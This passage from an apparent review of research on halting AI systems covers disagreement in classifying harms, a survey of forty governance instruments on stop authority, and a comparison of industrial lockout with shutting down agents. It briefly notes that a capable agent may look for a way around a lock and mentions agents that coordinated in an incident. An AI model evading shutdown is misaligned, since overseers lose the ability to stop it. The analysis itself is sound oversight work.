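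The classifications are also uncertain. The two models agreed on what had stopped the system in about 80% of cases, but they agreed on whether a stop had been feasible in only about 60%. On a scale where 0 is agreement by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, these results scored 0.46 and 0.32 respectively. When Perez rechecked 24 difficult cases on which the models agreed, he changed five. The split between missing authority and missing technology has no agreement figure, and it depends heavily on Perez's decision to class harm from deepfakes that spread through platforms as a lack of authority. He accepts that no technology can reliably screen out these deepfakes in advance, and a reader who gives that problem more weight would reclassify many of the 506 cases as a lack of technology.

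I find the broad result persuasive for harms such as defamation and biased decisions, where someone could have switched the system off but had no duty or authority to do so.

### Forty sets of rules

Perez's survey of forty AI governance instruments helps explain why that authority is so often missing. He recorded whether each one lets a public body order a halt, obliges a company to carry one out, or requires the system's makers to build in a way to halt it. Only seven have a binding requirement for any of these, and only three of those, from the EU, Korea and Vietnam, are aimed at a system in operation. The others mostly provide for suspending a service or withdrawing permission to use it. None of the forty fully covers coordination, preservation or resumption.

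The proportion depends on what counts as an instrument. Thirteen of the forty are American state laws on companion chatbots, none of which has a binding stop requirement. Without them, the proportion would be seven of 27, or 26% instead of 18%. Perez also leaves out laws on older activities that now use AI, such as vehicle codes. Some of those let officials take a driverless vehicle off the road. The survey covers what the rules require, so it can't show how well any company would carry out a stop.

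### From factories to AI developers

The industrial evidence applies best to AI systems where it concerns human behavior. Workers skip locks, and colleagues restart machines when they can't see the person working on them. Nothing about software makes either mistake less likely. The small number of deaths after an attempted lockout is a much poorer guide to AI systems. A padlock on a breaker stays locked no matter what the machine does, but someone locking an agent can leave a whole program unlocked, as the operator did in the drill. A capable agent may also look for a way around the lock.

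Real stops give some idea of how fast AI developers can act. When the US government restricted Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic had 90 minutes to take it down, according to the headline of an Axios report that Perez cites. That deadline doesn't show how long the takedown took or when the last session ended. METR and Redwood Research investigated how the agents in the Hugging Face incident behaved, reasoned and worked together, which is useful but different from timing a stop. AWS's guidance recommends drills but gives no results from any. These sources don't establish whether an AI developer has published the results of a timed drill or an independent audit of its stop procedure.

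Outside evaluators could do such an audit if a developer agreed. The METR employees who work inside Anthropic, for instance, could choose the hour of an unannounced drill, take the times from logs that the agents can't change, and publish how many running processes the staff missed.
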